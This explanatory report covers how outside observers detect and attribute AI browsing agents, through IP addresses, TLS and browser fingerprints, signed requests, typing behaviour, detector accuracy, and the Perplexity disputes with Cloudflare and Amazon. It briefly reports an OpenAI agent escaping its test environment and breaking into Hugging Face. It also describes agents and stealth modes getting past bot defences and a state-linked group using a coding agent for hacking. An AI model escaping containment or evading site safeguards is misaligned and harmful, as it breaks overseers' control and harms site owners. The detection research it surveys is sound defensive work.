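# Studying AI agents on the open web from outside: detection, attribution and what only providers can see

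## What can be seen of an AI agent from outside

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The goal might be to book a flight, reply to a post, fix a bug in someone's code or break into a server. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes an instruction, observes the current state of a page or system, works out a next step, carries it out with a tool and uses the result in its next decision.

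An AI agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it to work, knows its instructions. The provider, the company that runs the model or the agent service, has logs of the prompts and the accounts behind them. Nearly everyone else who encounters the agent, such as a website owner, forum moderator, researcher or attack victim, is an outside observer who can see only its actions and the technical traces they leave. Website owners have tried to tell bots from people for about two decades, but agents are harder to distinguish from people because many use real browsers and do the things that people do.

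### One flight booking, taken apart

A browsing agent is an AI agent that operates websites through a browser. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, gave seven of them a flight to book on a honey site, a website built to record its visitors for research. The agents had to work through a form with text fields, date pickers, drop-down menus and toggles. All of them managed it, mostly within three minutes, though the open-source agent Skyvern sometimes needed ten. On a real airline's site, the same booking would involve these parts:

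| Part | Its role | What reaches the airline | Who has the fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Wants the ticket | Passenger and payment details, perhaps someone else's | Operator; provider, for the account |
| Prompt | States the task | Nothing directly | Operator and provider |
| Model | Picks each next action | Nothing directly | Provider |
| Harness | Shows the model the page and carries out its actions | The manner of typing, scrolling and clicking | Whoever runs the harness |
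| Browser | Loads the pages | Its declared name, connection settings, fonts, plug-ins | Whoever runs the browser |
| Host machine | Runs the browser | Network address, screen size, time zone | Operator for a laptop, provider for a cloud service |
| Website | Serves the form | Everything above, if the site collects it | Airline, and any network company in front of it |

The two parts that people most want to know about, the prompt and the model, are the two that leave no direct trace on the site. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, set out how the evidence splits. For each call to the model, the provider has the input, the output, the time and the account. If the harness runs on the operator's own equipment, the provider has no view of what the agent then does in the world, except as the harness reports it back to the model. The airline has the clicks without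 the words. (A service that also runs the browser in its own cloud can record both.)

The airline can get several layers of information, but most of them take some work to obtain. An ordinary server log holds the time, the client's IP address, the type of request, the page, a status code and the user agent string, which is the text a client sends to identify its browser or bot. A client can falsify that text, and the string can mislead even when the client hasn't. *Shy Guys* (Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues, 2026) includes a string that describes an Intel Mac but came from Safari on a MacBook with an M5 chip, because browsers now send generic values to protect their users' privacy.

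Besides its log, a site can examine how each encrypted connection opens. The client starts with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of the list vary with the software (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*). A TLS fingerprint is a short summary of that message. To learn about fonts, screen size or mouse movement, the site must put a script on the page, and the visitor's browser must run it.

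How much the host machine reveals about an agent depends partly on where the agent runs. The cloud agent Manus nearly always reached Wang and colleagues' site from a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory, six processor cores and its clock set to universal time, a setup that most travellers' computers don't have. Agents that run on the user's own computer show that computer's traits instead. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use produced identical browser fingerprints.

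The harness affects how an agent acts on a page. Skyvern's source code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest at intervals of 10 milliseconds. The honey site measured an interval of 9.52 milliseconds, which is good evidence of Skyvern but not of which model chose the words. Harnesses also differ in how they present a page to the model. Some supply screenshots, so the model has to scroll to find a button further down. Others supply the page's underlying code, where the model may find the same button without scrolling.

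One task can also look like two visitors. While Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet worked through the honey site in a local browser, separate requests arrived under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. Wang and colleagues traced these requests by IP address to the providers' servers. A site owner who blocked the named bots would have thought the defence was working, but the agent in the local browser would still have completed the booking.

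In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence was split between the two companies. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

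### The kinds of AI traffic

Plenty of AI traffic only reads pages. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to train future models, and search crawlers collect them for an index. Fetchers retrieve a page when a chatbot needs it to answer someone. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for visits prompted by a user's question. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User into the same three categories. A crawler's name does not always identify the crawl's only purpose, because OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both training and search if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot.

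Fetchers and browsing agents both act for a particular user, but they leave very different evidence. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pages where some text appeared only after a script had run. None of the three services returned that text. So a script that records typing and mouse movement never starts when a fetcher requests a page, and the site has only its server log and the connection data. Browsing agents load the page in full. Some identify themselves, such as Google-Agent, which covers agents that run on Google's infrastructure and act at a user's request. An agent inside someone's own browser may look like that person in the server log.

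AI agents with social media accounts leave a record of their posts, when they posted, their votes and their replies. On most networks, agents post alongside people, but Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, allows only AI agents to post. Humans take part through the agents they configure.

Hacking agents probe servers and try to break in. The victim can see only the requests, the network traffic and the accounts the intruder used. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. "Hacking agent" describes a use rather than a type of software, since developers use the same product for ordinary work.

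Counts of "agents" from different sources may not be comparable, because they use different categories. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* presents the scheme Cloudflare introduced in July 2026, whose Agent class includes both chatbot fetchers and agents that drive a browser. Wang and colleagues put these in separate categories, so a fetcher that reads one page and leaves would count as agent traffic under Cloudflare's scheme but not under theirs.

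### Where to watch from

A site's own logs give the closest outside view of an AI agent, but they miss answers drawn from a stored copy of a page. Chen and colleagues planted unguessable codes in their test pages and asked a chatbot service for one of them. Then they used another account to ask for a different code on the same page. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services gave the right answer in every completed trial without a new request to the site. They had kept the page and reused it, for about half an hour in OpenAI's case and for up to a day or more in the other two. A log therefore shows how often a page was fetched, but nobody outside the provider knows how many answers each fetch has served.

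A site owner can also mistake one agent for several visitors. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question. Its requests came from addresses on more than a thousand networks and carried the user agent strings of ordinary Mac browsers. Chen and colleagues could attribute these requests only because they had put a tag in each web address they gave the service. Without the tag, a site owner would have seen what looked like a handful of unrelated Mac users.

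A network company that handles traffic for many sites can follow a client from one to the next. Cloudflare is the main example, with a share of more than 20% of the web according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. It still can't see most of the web, and it can't always tell what the bots it does see are for. By the company's own figures, more than a third of crawler activity comes from bots that mix search, training and agent use, and neither Cloudflare nor the site can tell from a request which of these purposes it serves. Outsiders see only the totals Cloudflare publishes, in categories it chooses. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it has a commercial interest in how the problem is described.

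Researchers can study public posts without anyone's permission. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first twelve days, about half of everything on the site at the time. They did not have the instructions each agent's owner wrote, and what researchers can infer from a post depends largely on those instructions.

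Public code is better labelled, but unevenly. Some coding agents list themselves as co-author of a commit, which is a saved change. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for these credits and for agents named as authors, and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. Other researchers look for the settings files that coding agents read, such as CLAUDE.md. Such a file shows that someone prepared for an agent, but doesn't prove that the agent wrote anything. Some projects also use agents without one, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) had to search separately for these "silent adopters". *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, compared agents found through commits with agents found through pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. The two groups barely overlapped, so a study that counts only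 commits measures a different set of tools from one that counts only pull requests. Neither method detects agent code that a developer pastes in and signs alone.

People also publish their own conversations with chatbots and agents, as screenshots or shared links. These are valuable because they usually include the prompt, which the other sources lack. They are also the most selective source, because users post what surprised or annoyed them, and someone who runs agents for fraud has no reason to share anything. Users can also crop or fake screenshots.

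These sources also differ in who can check them. Posts, commits and a provider's published list of bot names are public, so anyone can collect them again and test a claim. IP addresses, connection data and mouse events exist only in the records of the site that received them, and social platforms keep login data that their readers never get. A site's owner still observes the agent from outside, but has data that others see only if the owner releases it. Privacy is a good reason to release little. Van Boxem and colleagues anonymised the IP addresses in their logs and chose not to match them to individual users, which made their results somewhat less accurate. So "visible from outside" can mean visible to anyone or only to one company, and a method that works for the company may be no use to a researcher.

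### Five questions

An observer who meets a suspicious visitor or account has five questions to answer. Each needs different evidence, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the next.

1. Is it automated? Feed readers, uptime monitors and search crawlers all are, and most of them have nothing to do with language models.
2. Is a language model driving it? A fixed script and an AI agent can control the browser through the same tool. Skyvern uses Playwright, a standard program for automating browsers, so traces of Playwright settle the first question and not this one.
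3. Which product or model is it? These are separate matters. Kang and colleagues ran three harnesses (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell them apart. The differences must have come from the software around the model. The reverse problem is common too: Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found that nearly all of the 30 agents they catalogued rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so naming the model narrows down the product very little.
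4. Who runs it? Lee and Becker point out that the company that built a bot is increasingly not the one that operates it. "This is ChatGPT Agent" identifies a product with a great many customers.
5. Does it act alone, or does a person direct it? Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a single post cannot settle this. Whatever an agent writes unprompted, some private instruction could have produced the same text. They treat the question as yes or no for simplicity, though real instructions run from "be helpful" to an exact script.

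### Counting a detector's mistakes

Researchers report how well a method answers such questions with a few standard measures, all of which come from one table of counts. Van Boxem and colleagues' detector makes a convenient example. It reads only server logs, checks the user agent string for signs of a bot and looks at whether the client ever asked for the site's small tab icon. It caught 67.7% of bot traffic and wrongly flagged 3% of human traffic. Applied to an invented sample of 1,000 requests from bots and 1,000 from people, those rates give:

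| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 677 | 323 | 1,000 |
| People | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of automated requests that the detector flags, here 677 of 1,000, or 67.7%. The false positive rate is the share of humans that it wrongly labels as automated, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are actually automated, here 677 of 707, or 95.8%.

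F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. In this example it is 0.79. When a classifier has to choose among several products, each product has its own precision, recall and F1. Researchers often report an average, which can hide poor performance on one product.

The base rate here is the share of all requests that come from bots. In the table it is 50%, close to common estimates for web requests overall. It is easy to overlook because it affects precision but not recall or the false positive rate. If only 20 of the 2,000 requests came from bots, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would correctly flag about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 59 requests from people. Precision would fall from 95.8% to about 19%.

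## Checking who an agent says it is

False alarms like these happen because detection relies on guesswork. When a bot gives its name, a site can check that name instead, which takes less effort than any other test.

### Names and addresses

An agent's claimed name appears in its user agent string. A browser's string follows a fixed pattern: the token Mozilla/5.0, which nearly every browser sends for historical reasons, then the operating system, the engine that draws the page, and the browser's name and version. Operators who want their bots recognized put the bot's name in the string. Van Boxem and colleagues search for words such as "bot", "crawler" and "spider", then check a crowdsourced list, because some names, such as ChatGPT-User, contain none of those words.

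They accept a visitor's claim to be a bot. That is sensible for deciding whether the visitor is automated, but it doesn't establish whose bot it is. Anyone can send ChatGPT-User's user-agent string by changing one setting in curl, a common command-line program for requesting web pages.

A user-agent string that claims to come from a browser can also reveal a bot. Van Boxem and colleagues flag strings that don't begin with Mozilla/5.0 and strings that name a browser version at least two years out of date, since real browsers update themselves. A bot that copies a current browser's string passes both checks and may share that string with many other requests. A single string, for Chrome 139 on Windows 10, accounted for about 37% of the 4.6 million requests in their logs.

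A site can check a declared name by comparing the visitor's IP address with the list the provider publishes for that bot. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because the site sends its reply there. If a visitor calls itself ChatGPT-User but its address isn't on OpenAI's list, the site has good reason to doubt the name.

Address lists have their own weaknesses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many providers rent their servers from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes them as its own. Little then ties an address to the provider renting it. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. Address lists also don't help identify an agent that runs on a customer's laptop, or a service like xAI's fetcher, which spreads its requests over many networks.

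### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the September 2026 draft for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The method uses a pair of keys. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, and a signature made with the private key passes a check only against its public partner. It works like this:

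1. The provider publishes its public key at a web address that it controls.
2. When the bot requests a page, it signs parts of the request. These must include either the site's domain or the full address of the page, along with the web address where the public key can be found. The bot sends the signature with the request, and states which key it used and when the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from that web address, unless it already has a copy.
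4. The site checks the signature against the key. If it passes, the site can allow, limit or block that provider's address much as it would a bot's name. A network company that sits in front of the site can do the checking instead.

Until the site has fetched the key, the web address in the request is only a claim, like a user agent string. The site must also remember which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at their own address and the site stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but gives OpenAI's address. If the site looks up the key without checking which address it came from, it would accept the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI could not notice or stop this, because the site would never have contacted OpenAI.

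A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They also don't cover how a user directs the agent. If someone used a signing agent to try stolen passwords, its requests would still carry valid signatures.

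The signature may not cover which page the bot is requesting. In the draft's example, the bot signs only the site's domain and the address of the key, and the signature lasts 11,111 seconds, a little over three hours. Anyone who copied it could attach it to a request for any other page on that site until it expired. Bots can prevent this by signing more of the request, but the draft doesn't require it.

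The scheme is harder to apply to agents that run on a customer's own computer. Every request needs a signature, so the provider must either put a key on each customer's machine, where someone could copy it, or sign each request on its own servers. A provider can also abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

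### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents in their index disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Six of the 30 explicitly use user-agent strings like Chrome's and connect from home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about how the agent accesses websites or whether it obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which of a site's pages bots may request. Browser Use advertises that its agents get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

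These figures count products and what their makers have published about them. An agent may identify itself even if its maker hasn't documented this, and the index gives a rarely used agent the same weight as ChatGPT Agent. The finding on signatures is also dated. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, now signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced request signing in May 2026 and that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. Lumar still describes the method as niche on the open web. Lists of adopters don't show what share of agent traffic is signed, and a large company can appear on one while signing only some of its requests.

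Counts of bots by name miss any bot that the tracker mistakes for a person. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 websites that use the company's tracking tools. The fifteen most active types of bot make up 99.9% of the bot activity it counts, and they don't include its category for AI agents that use a real browser. Either such agents are very rare on those sites or the tools mostly don't recognise them. The company also reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time, but this probably overstates compliance among bots in general because it leaves out the bots mistaken for people.

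DataDome, which sells bot protection, found more browsing agents, though they were still a small share of AI traffic. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company counted 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents of all kinds over the quarter. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, made 19.5 million requests in its first nine days. In a sample of these requests, 99.3% came from cloud and content delivery networks rather than home connections. A site could use that to pick out traffic like Muse's even if the agent didn't declare its name, although plenty of other software also runs in the cloud.

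### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

As sites start to let AI agents in, the agents' names become useful to attackers. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent over one week in October 2026. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

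The figures come from Cequence, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. By its count, this one operation made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents it saw across five industries that week, so counting agents by the names they gave would have been mostly wrong. The pattern of visits is strong evidence of an attack, but weaker evidence of a false name, because someone could set a real agent to try stolen passwords. An address list or a signature would be a more direct way to check the name, if the real agent's provider offered either.

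It is harder to learn how common such impersonation is. Abu-Fadel also covers a survey by Fingerprint, another company in the business, in which 79% of 300 leaders in US financial services reported detecting malicious bots that posed as AI assistants or search crawlers. That figure is the share who believe their firms have seen at least one case, not a rate per visit, and it combines AI assistants with search crawlers, which bots were imitating long before AI agents existed. The respondents also seem overconfident, since 95% thought they could tell real assistants from impostors but only 45% reported catching and stopping fakes in real time.

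In Cequence's other main case, by contrast, the visitors all presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic first appeared on a large telecom carrier's sites the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices in shopping carts.

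A browser update exposed this traffic. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of this traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. That is good evidence of a single operator, because a company managing a fleet of cloud browsers would update them together, while thousands of separate customers wouldn't all update that quickly. The evidence linking the traffic to the new agent is mainly the launch date, which is suggestive but doesn't rule out another service. The carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring because Cequence had scored it as automated but not malicious.

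Even when an agent identifies itself truthfully, it may be responsible for only part of a visit. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe sessions on Cloudflare's network that pass from a person to an agent and back, such as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service and makes the Comet browser, of crawling sites that had disallowed it. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and whose robots.txt files forbade all bots. It then asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived with the user agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's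 published list. It estimated this undeclared traffic at three to six million requests a day across its network.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic. It said most of those millions of requests belonged to Browserbase, a cloud browser service that has many customers and that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling, so rules written for crawlers shouldn't apply.

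Cloudflare's evidence from its test sites is stronger than its daily total. The test sites were new and unlisted, so a request that followed a question about them very probably came from that question. In its second argument, Perplexity defends such requests and doesn't deny them. For the daily total, Cloudflare had to recognise Perplexity's traffic on sites it hadn't asked about, and outsiders couldn't repeat that analysis. If Perplexity shared a browser service with other companies, the count could easily have included some of their requests.

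Without a court order, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic. According to Lee and Elmore, Cloudflare now defines a verified bot as one that declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. The second condition goes well beyond checking identity, and Cloudflare itself judges whether a bot has met it.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

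Amazon's complaint concerns Comet, a Perplexity agent that works inside a customer's own browser. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Comet was shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity had refused. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the barrier.

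The Chrome name is weak evidence of disguise. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that Comet builds on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and Meunier and Major observe that an agent may present itself as Chromium just so that pages display properly. Perplexity's refusal to add anything that would identify the agent is stronger evidence, and so is the quick update if Amazon is right about its purpose. Amazon has its own interests here, since it offers a rival shopping assistant, Rufus.

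Perplexity answered that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In court, Perplexity argued that its computers never accessed Amazon's. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

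On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on the route the data takes. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. An address list is no use to Amazon because the requests come from the customer's own connection.

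The judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left other claims open, so they didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and it declined on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That is the latest ruling, but Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

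Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that a site can't use robots.txt to turn away an agent that gives no name to list. Yet people who sent Muse to Amazon that weekend saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon had evidently found another way to recognise it.

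## Telling agents from people by their technical traces and behaviour

An agent that doesn't identify itself still leaves traces when it connects to a site, requests pages and acts on them. These traces reach the site in a fixed order. The IP address comes first, followed by the TLS fingerprint as the encrypted connection opens, and then the HTTP headers, the lines of information sent with each request. Browser attributes, such as fonts and screen size, arrive once a script on the page has run. Behaviour comes last because the visitor has to do something first. The early traces describe the visitor's network and software, which agents often share with people, so a site often can't rely on them alone, even though doing so would save a lot of work.

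Fayolle and colleagues measured the first four layers. In January and February 2026 they sent 12 tools to honey sites: three scrapers that fetch a page's code without opening a browser, three programs that automate a browser, and six AI agents. Of the agents, OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' own computers, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and Browser Use ran in both places. For comparison, the researchers made 40 visits by hand from the same two Linux computers that ran the local agents. They started 1,449 visits in all and kept 1,383 after removing those that failed or that they couldn't match to their records.

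### Address and connection

An IP address shows which network a visitor comes from, and reputation services track which networks belong to data centres. People rarely browse from data centres, so such an address suggests automation. This worked for ChatGPT Agent, which always came from a single network. The service the researchers used classed 88% of its addresses as hosting or data-centre addresses. It worked much less well for the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern. Each came from more than 30 networks, and the service flagged at most 2% of their addresses, because both products route traffic through home connections. An agent running on the user's own computer has the user's IP address, so the address can't distinguish the agent from the user.

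A site that blocks an IP address because of one agent also turns away everyone else who shares it. Giotsas and Fayed point out in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address, the older and scarcer kind, may now be shared by hundreds or even thousands of people, because internet and mobile companies put many customers behind each one. They say blocking shared addresses harms users in developing regions most.

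Chrome and Firefox use different software libraries to open encrypted connections, and scrapers usually have their own, so a TLS fingerprint is a good way to spot a program that falsely claims to be Chrome. ChatGPT Agent was also easy to pick out because it offered 28 encryption methods, while Chrome offered 15 on the same type of connection. But OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and the local version of Browser Use ran in real Chrome and produced the same fingerprints as the researchers' own Chrome visits. Xu and Li (2026) found the same overlap in *Proof-of-Agentness*, which compared 12 people with scripted bots and agents on a shopping site.

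To measure how well a trait marks out a tool, Fayolle and colleagues defined a V-score. It applies to one value of one trait, such as a particular TLS fingerprint, and multiplies two numbers:

V-score = (share of the tool's own visits with that value) × (1 − share of all other visits with that value)

The V-score is high only if a value appears consistently in the tool's connections and rarely in other visitors' connections. In the researchers' own Chrome visits, for example, 9 of 20 connections had one particular fingerprint, a share of 0.45. About 84% of all other connections lacked it, so the V-score is 0.45 × 0.84, or 0.38. ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint appeared in all of its connections and in no others, so its V-score is 1 × 1 = 1.

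The second number depends on who else is in the sample. ChatGPT Agent's screen size, 1280 by 960 pixels, also scored 1, because nothing else in the study had a screen that size. On a busy site, some people would have the same screen size, so the score would fall.

### Headers and browser attributes

HTTP headers include the user agent string and, in ChatGPT Agent's case, a cryptographic signature. A site can catch some false strings by comparing them with what a script on the page detects, since the two would match in an ordinary browser. Crawl4AI's string, for example, named an older version of Chrome than the script found.

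Browser attributes are best at identifying cloud agents, because a provider tends to run many identical machines. Two studies, one by Fayolle and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores, an unusual number. Wang and colleagues also found that it had only one font, Calibri. Skyvern's cloud service reported 32 cores and was the only tool in Fayolle and colleagues' study to use Microsoft Edge.

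Local agents share most of these traces with their user. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, they reported the same eight cores as the researchers' computers, and Claude for Chrome carried cookies from the researchers' own visits. The remaining differences come from how each tool sets up its browser. The local version of Browser Use denied most permissions, which control access to things like the camera or the user's location. Claude for Chrome runs as an extension in the user's everyday browser, and its permissions looked much more like a person's.

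Fayolle and colleagues then trained a classifier to classify each visit by the tool that made it, or as human. They used 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing, and left out the scrapers, which don't run scripts.

| Layers used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS fingerprint | 0.454 |
| IP address | 0.596 |
| IP address and TLS fingerprint | 0.806 |
| Browser attributes and headers | 0.931 |
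| All of these | 0.993 |

With only the address and the TLS fingerprint, the classifier could identify the cloud agents but confused the local tools with one another. With browser attributes, it had real trouble only in distinguishing Browser Use's cloud service from the same service in stealth mode, which few site owners need to do.

### Stealth modes

Some agents offer a stealth mode, with settings meant to hide the signs of automation. Fayolle and colleagues tested one such mode for Browser Use and two for Crawl4AI, and found that they often made the agents easier to detect. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, let both agents through in their normal mode but blocked them in every stealth mode. Turnstile, Cloudflare's background check, blocked Crawl4AI in one of its stealth modes but not in its normal mode.

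The disguises failed because they introduced new oddities. For one permission, Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a value that doesn't exist in the web standard, so no real browser would report it. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data centres about 98% of the time, compared with 2% for its normal cloud service. The researchers couldn't tell whether that was deliberate or a configuration mistake. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in Skyvern, which reported New York time and a larger screen, while the other agents on the same Mac all reported Los Angeles time.

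In one clear exception, Cloudflare's free bot blocking stopped Crawl4AI in its normal mode but let it through in both stealth modes. These results also describe particular versions from early 2026, and a developer who reads about a faulty permission value can fix it.

### Which defences failed

Fayolle and colleagues put nine of their honey sites behind different defences and left a tenth open. A visit counted as a success if the agent submitted a form on the page. They tested the six agents in 16 configurations, which differed in model, mode or where the agent ran.

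| Defence | How it works | Configurations that got in, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 16 |
| User agent filter | Refuses bots by name | 16 |
| Anubis | Makes the browser solve a small computation | 16 |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser in the background | 14 |
| Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Challenge suspicious traffic and block known AI bots | 13 |
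| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores the visitor in the background | 10 |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | Sets a challenge for the visitor | 4 |
| robots.txt, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot blocking | Combined | 10 |
| robots.txt, filter, Anubis and Prosopo | Combined | 4 |

The three defences at the top stopped no agents. Anubis did stop all three scrapers, because they can't run its computation, so it is still useful against bulk copying. Cloudflare's bot blocking even let through cURL, a scraper that identified itself by name. The researchers found that the blocking acted only on traffic from known data centres, and theirs came from a university. OpenClaw got past all nine set-ups, as did Claude for Chrome when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.5.

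Prosopo's challenge did best, partly because the researchers counted refusals as blocks and Claude for Chrome refused to attempt it 20 times. Agents running on Claude models sometimes cited safety rules against bypassing human-verification checks, and an agent without such rules would have at least tried. The models tested are also old, and agents have become more capable since February 2026, so the table probably overstates how well the defences work.

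### Typing, scrolling and clicking

In FP-Agent, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues went on to the last layer, behaviour. They ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarising a forum discussion in a reply. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. A script on the honey site recorded 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. The researchers trained a classifier to label each session as one of the seven agents or "human", using 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing.

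With browser features alone, its F1 was 0.82. With behaviour alone it was 0.999, and with both it made no mistakes.

Typing gave some of the clearest differences. The script measured the gap between one key and the next and how long each key stayed down, both in thousandths of a second:

| Visitor | How it enters text | Average gap between keys (ms) | Average time a key stays down (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
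| Students | Type | 120.4 | 97.5 |
| Skyvern | Types the end of long texts, inserts the rest | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field directly, types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with a keyboard shortcut | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pastes; on Windows, first selects the old text with a shortcut | – | 3.0 |
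| Atlas | Pastes | – | – |

The students' gaps between keystrokes were more than ten times as long as any agent's. They also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, against less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. Students often pressed a key before letting go of the last one. How long a key stays down is weaker evidence, since Manus and ChatGPT Agent weren't very far from the human average. Pasting isn't conclusive either, because people do it too. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it, and only Claude for Chrome changed its method.

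The keystroke timings a site records don't always match those set in an agent's code. Browser Use's code specifies 18 milliseconds between keys and one millisecond for each press, but the honey site recorded 5.3 milliseconds between keys and 10.2 for each press. Wang and colleagues think the browser held some events back and then released them in bursts. If so, the same agent could leave a somewhat different pattern on a slower or busier computer.

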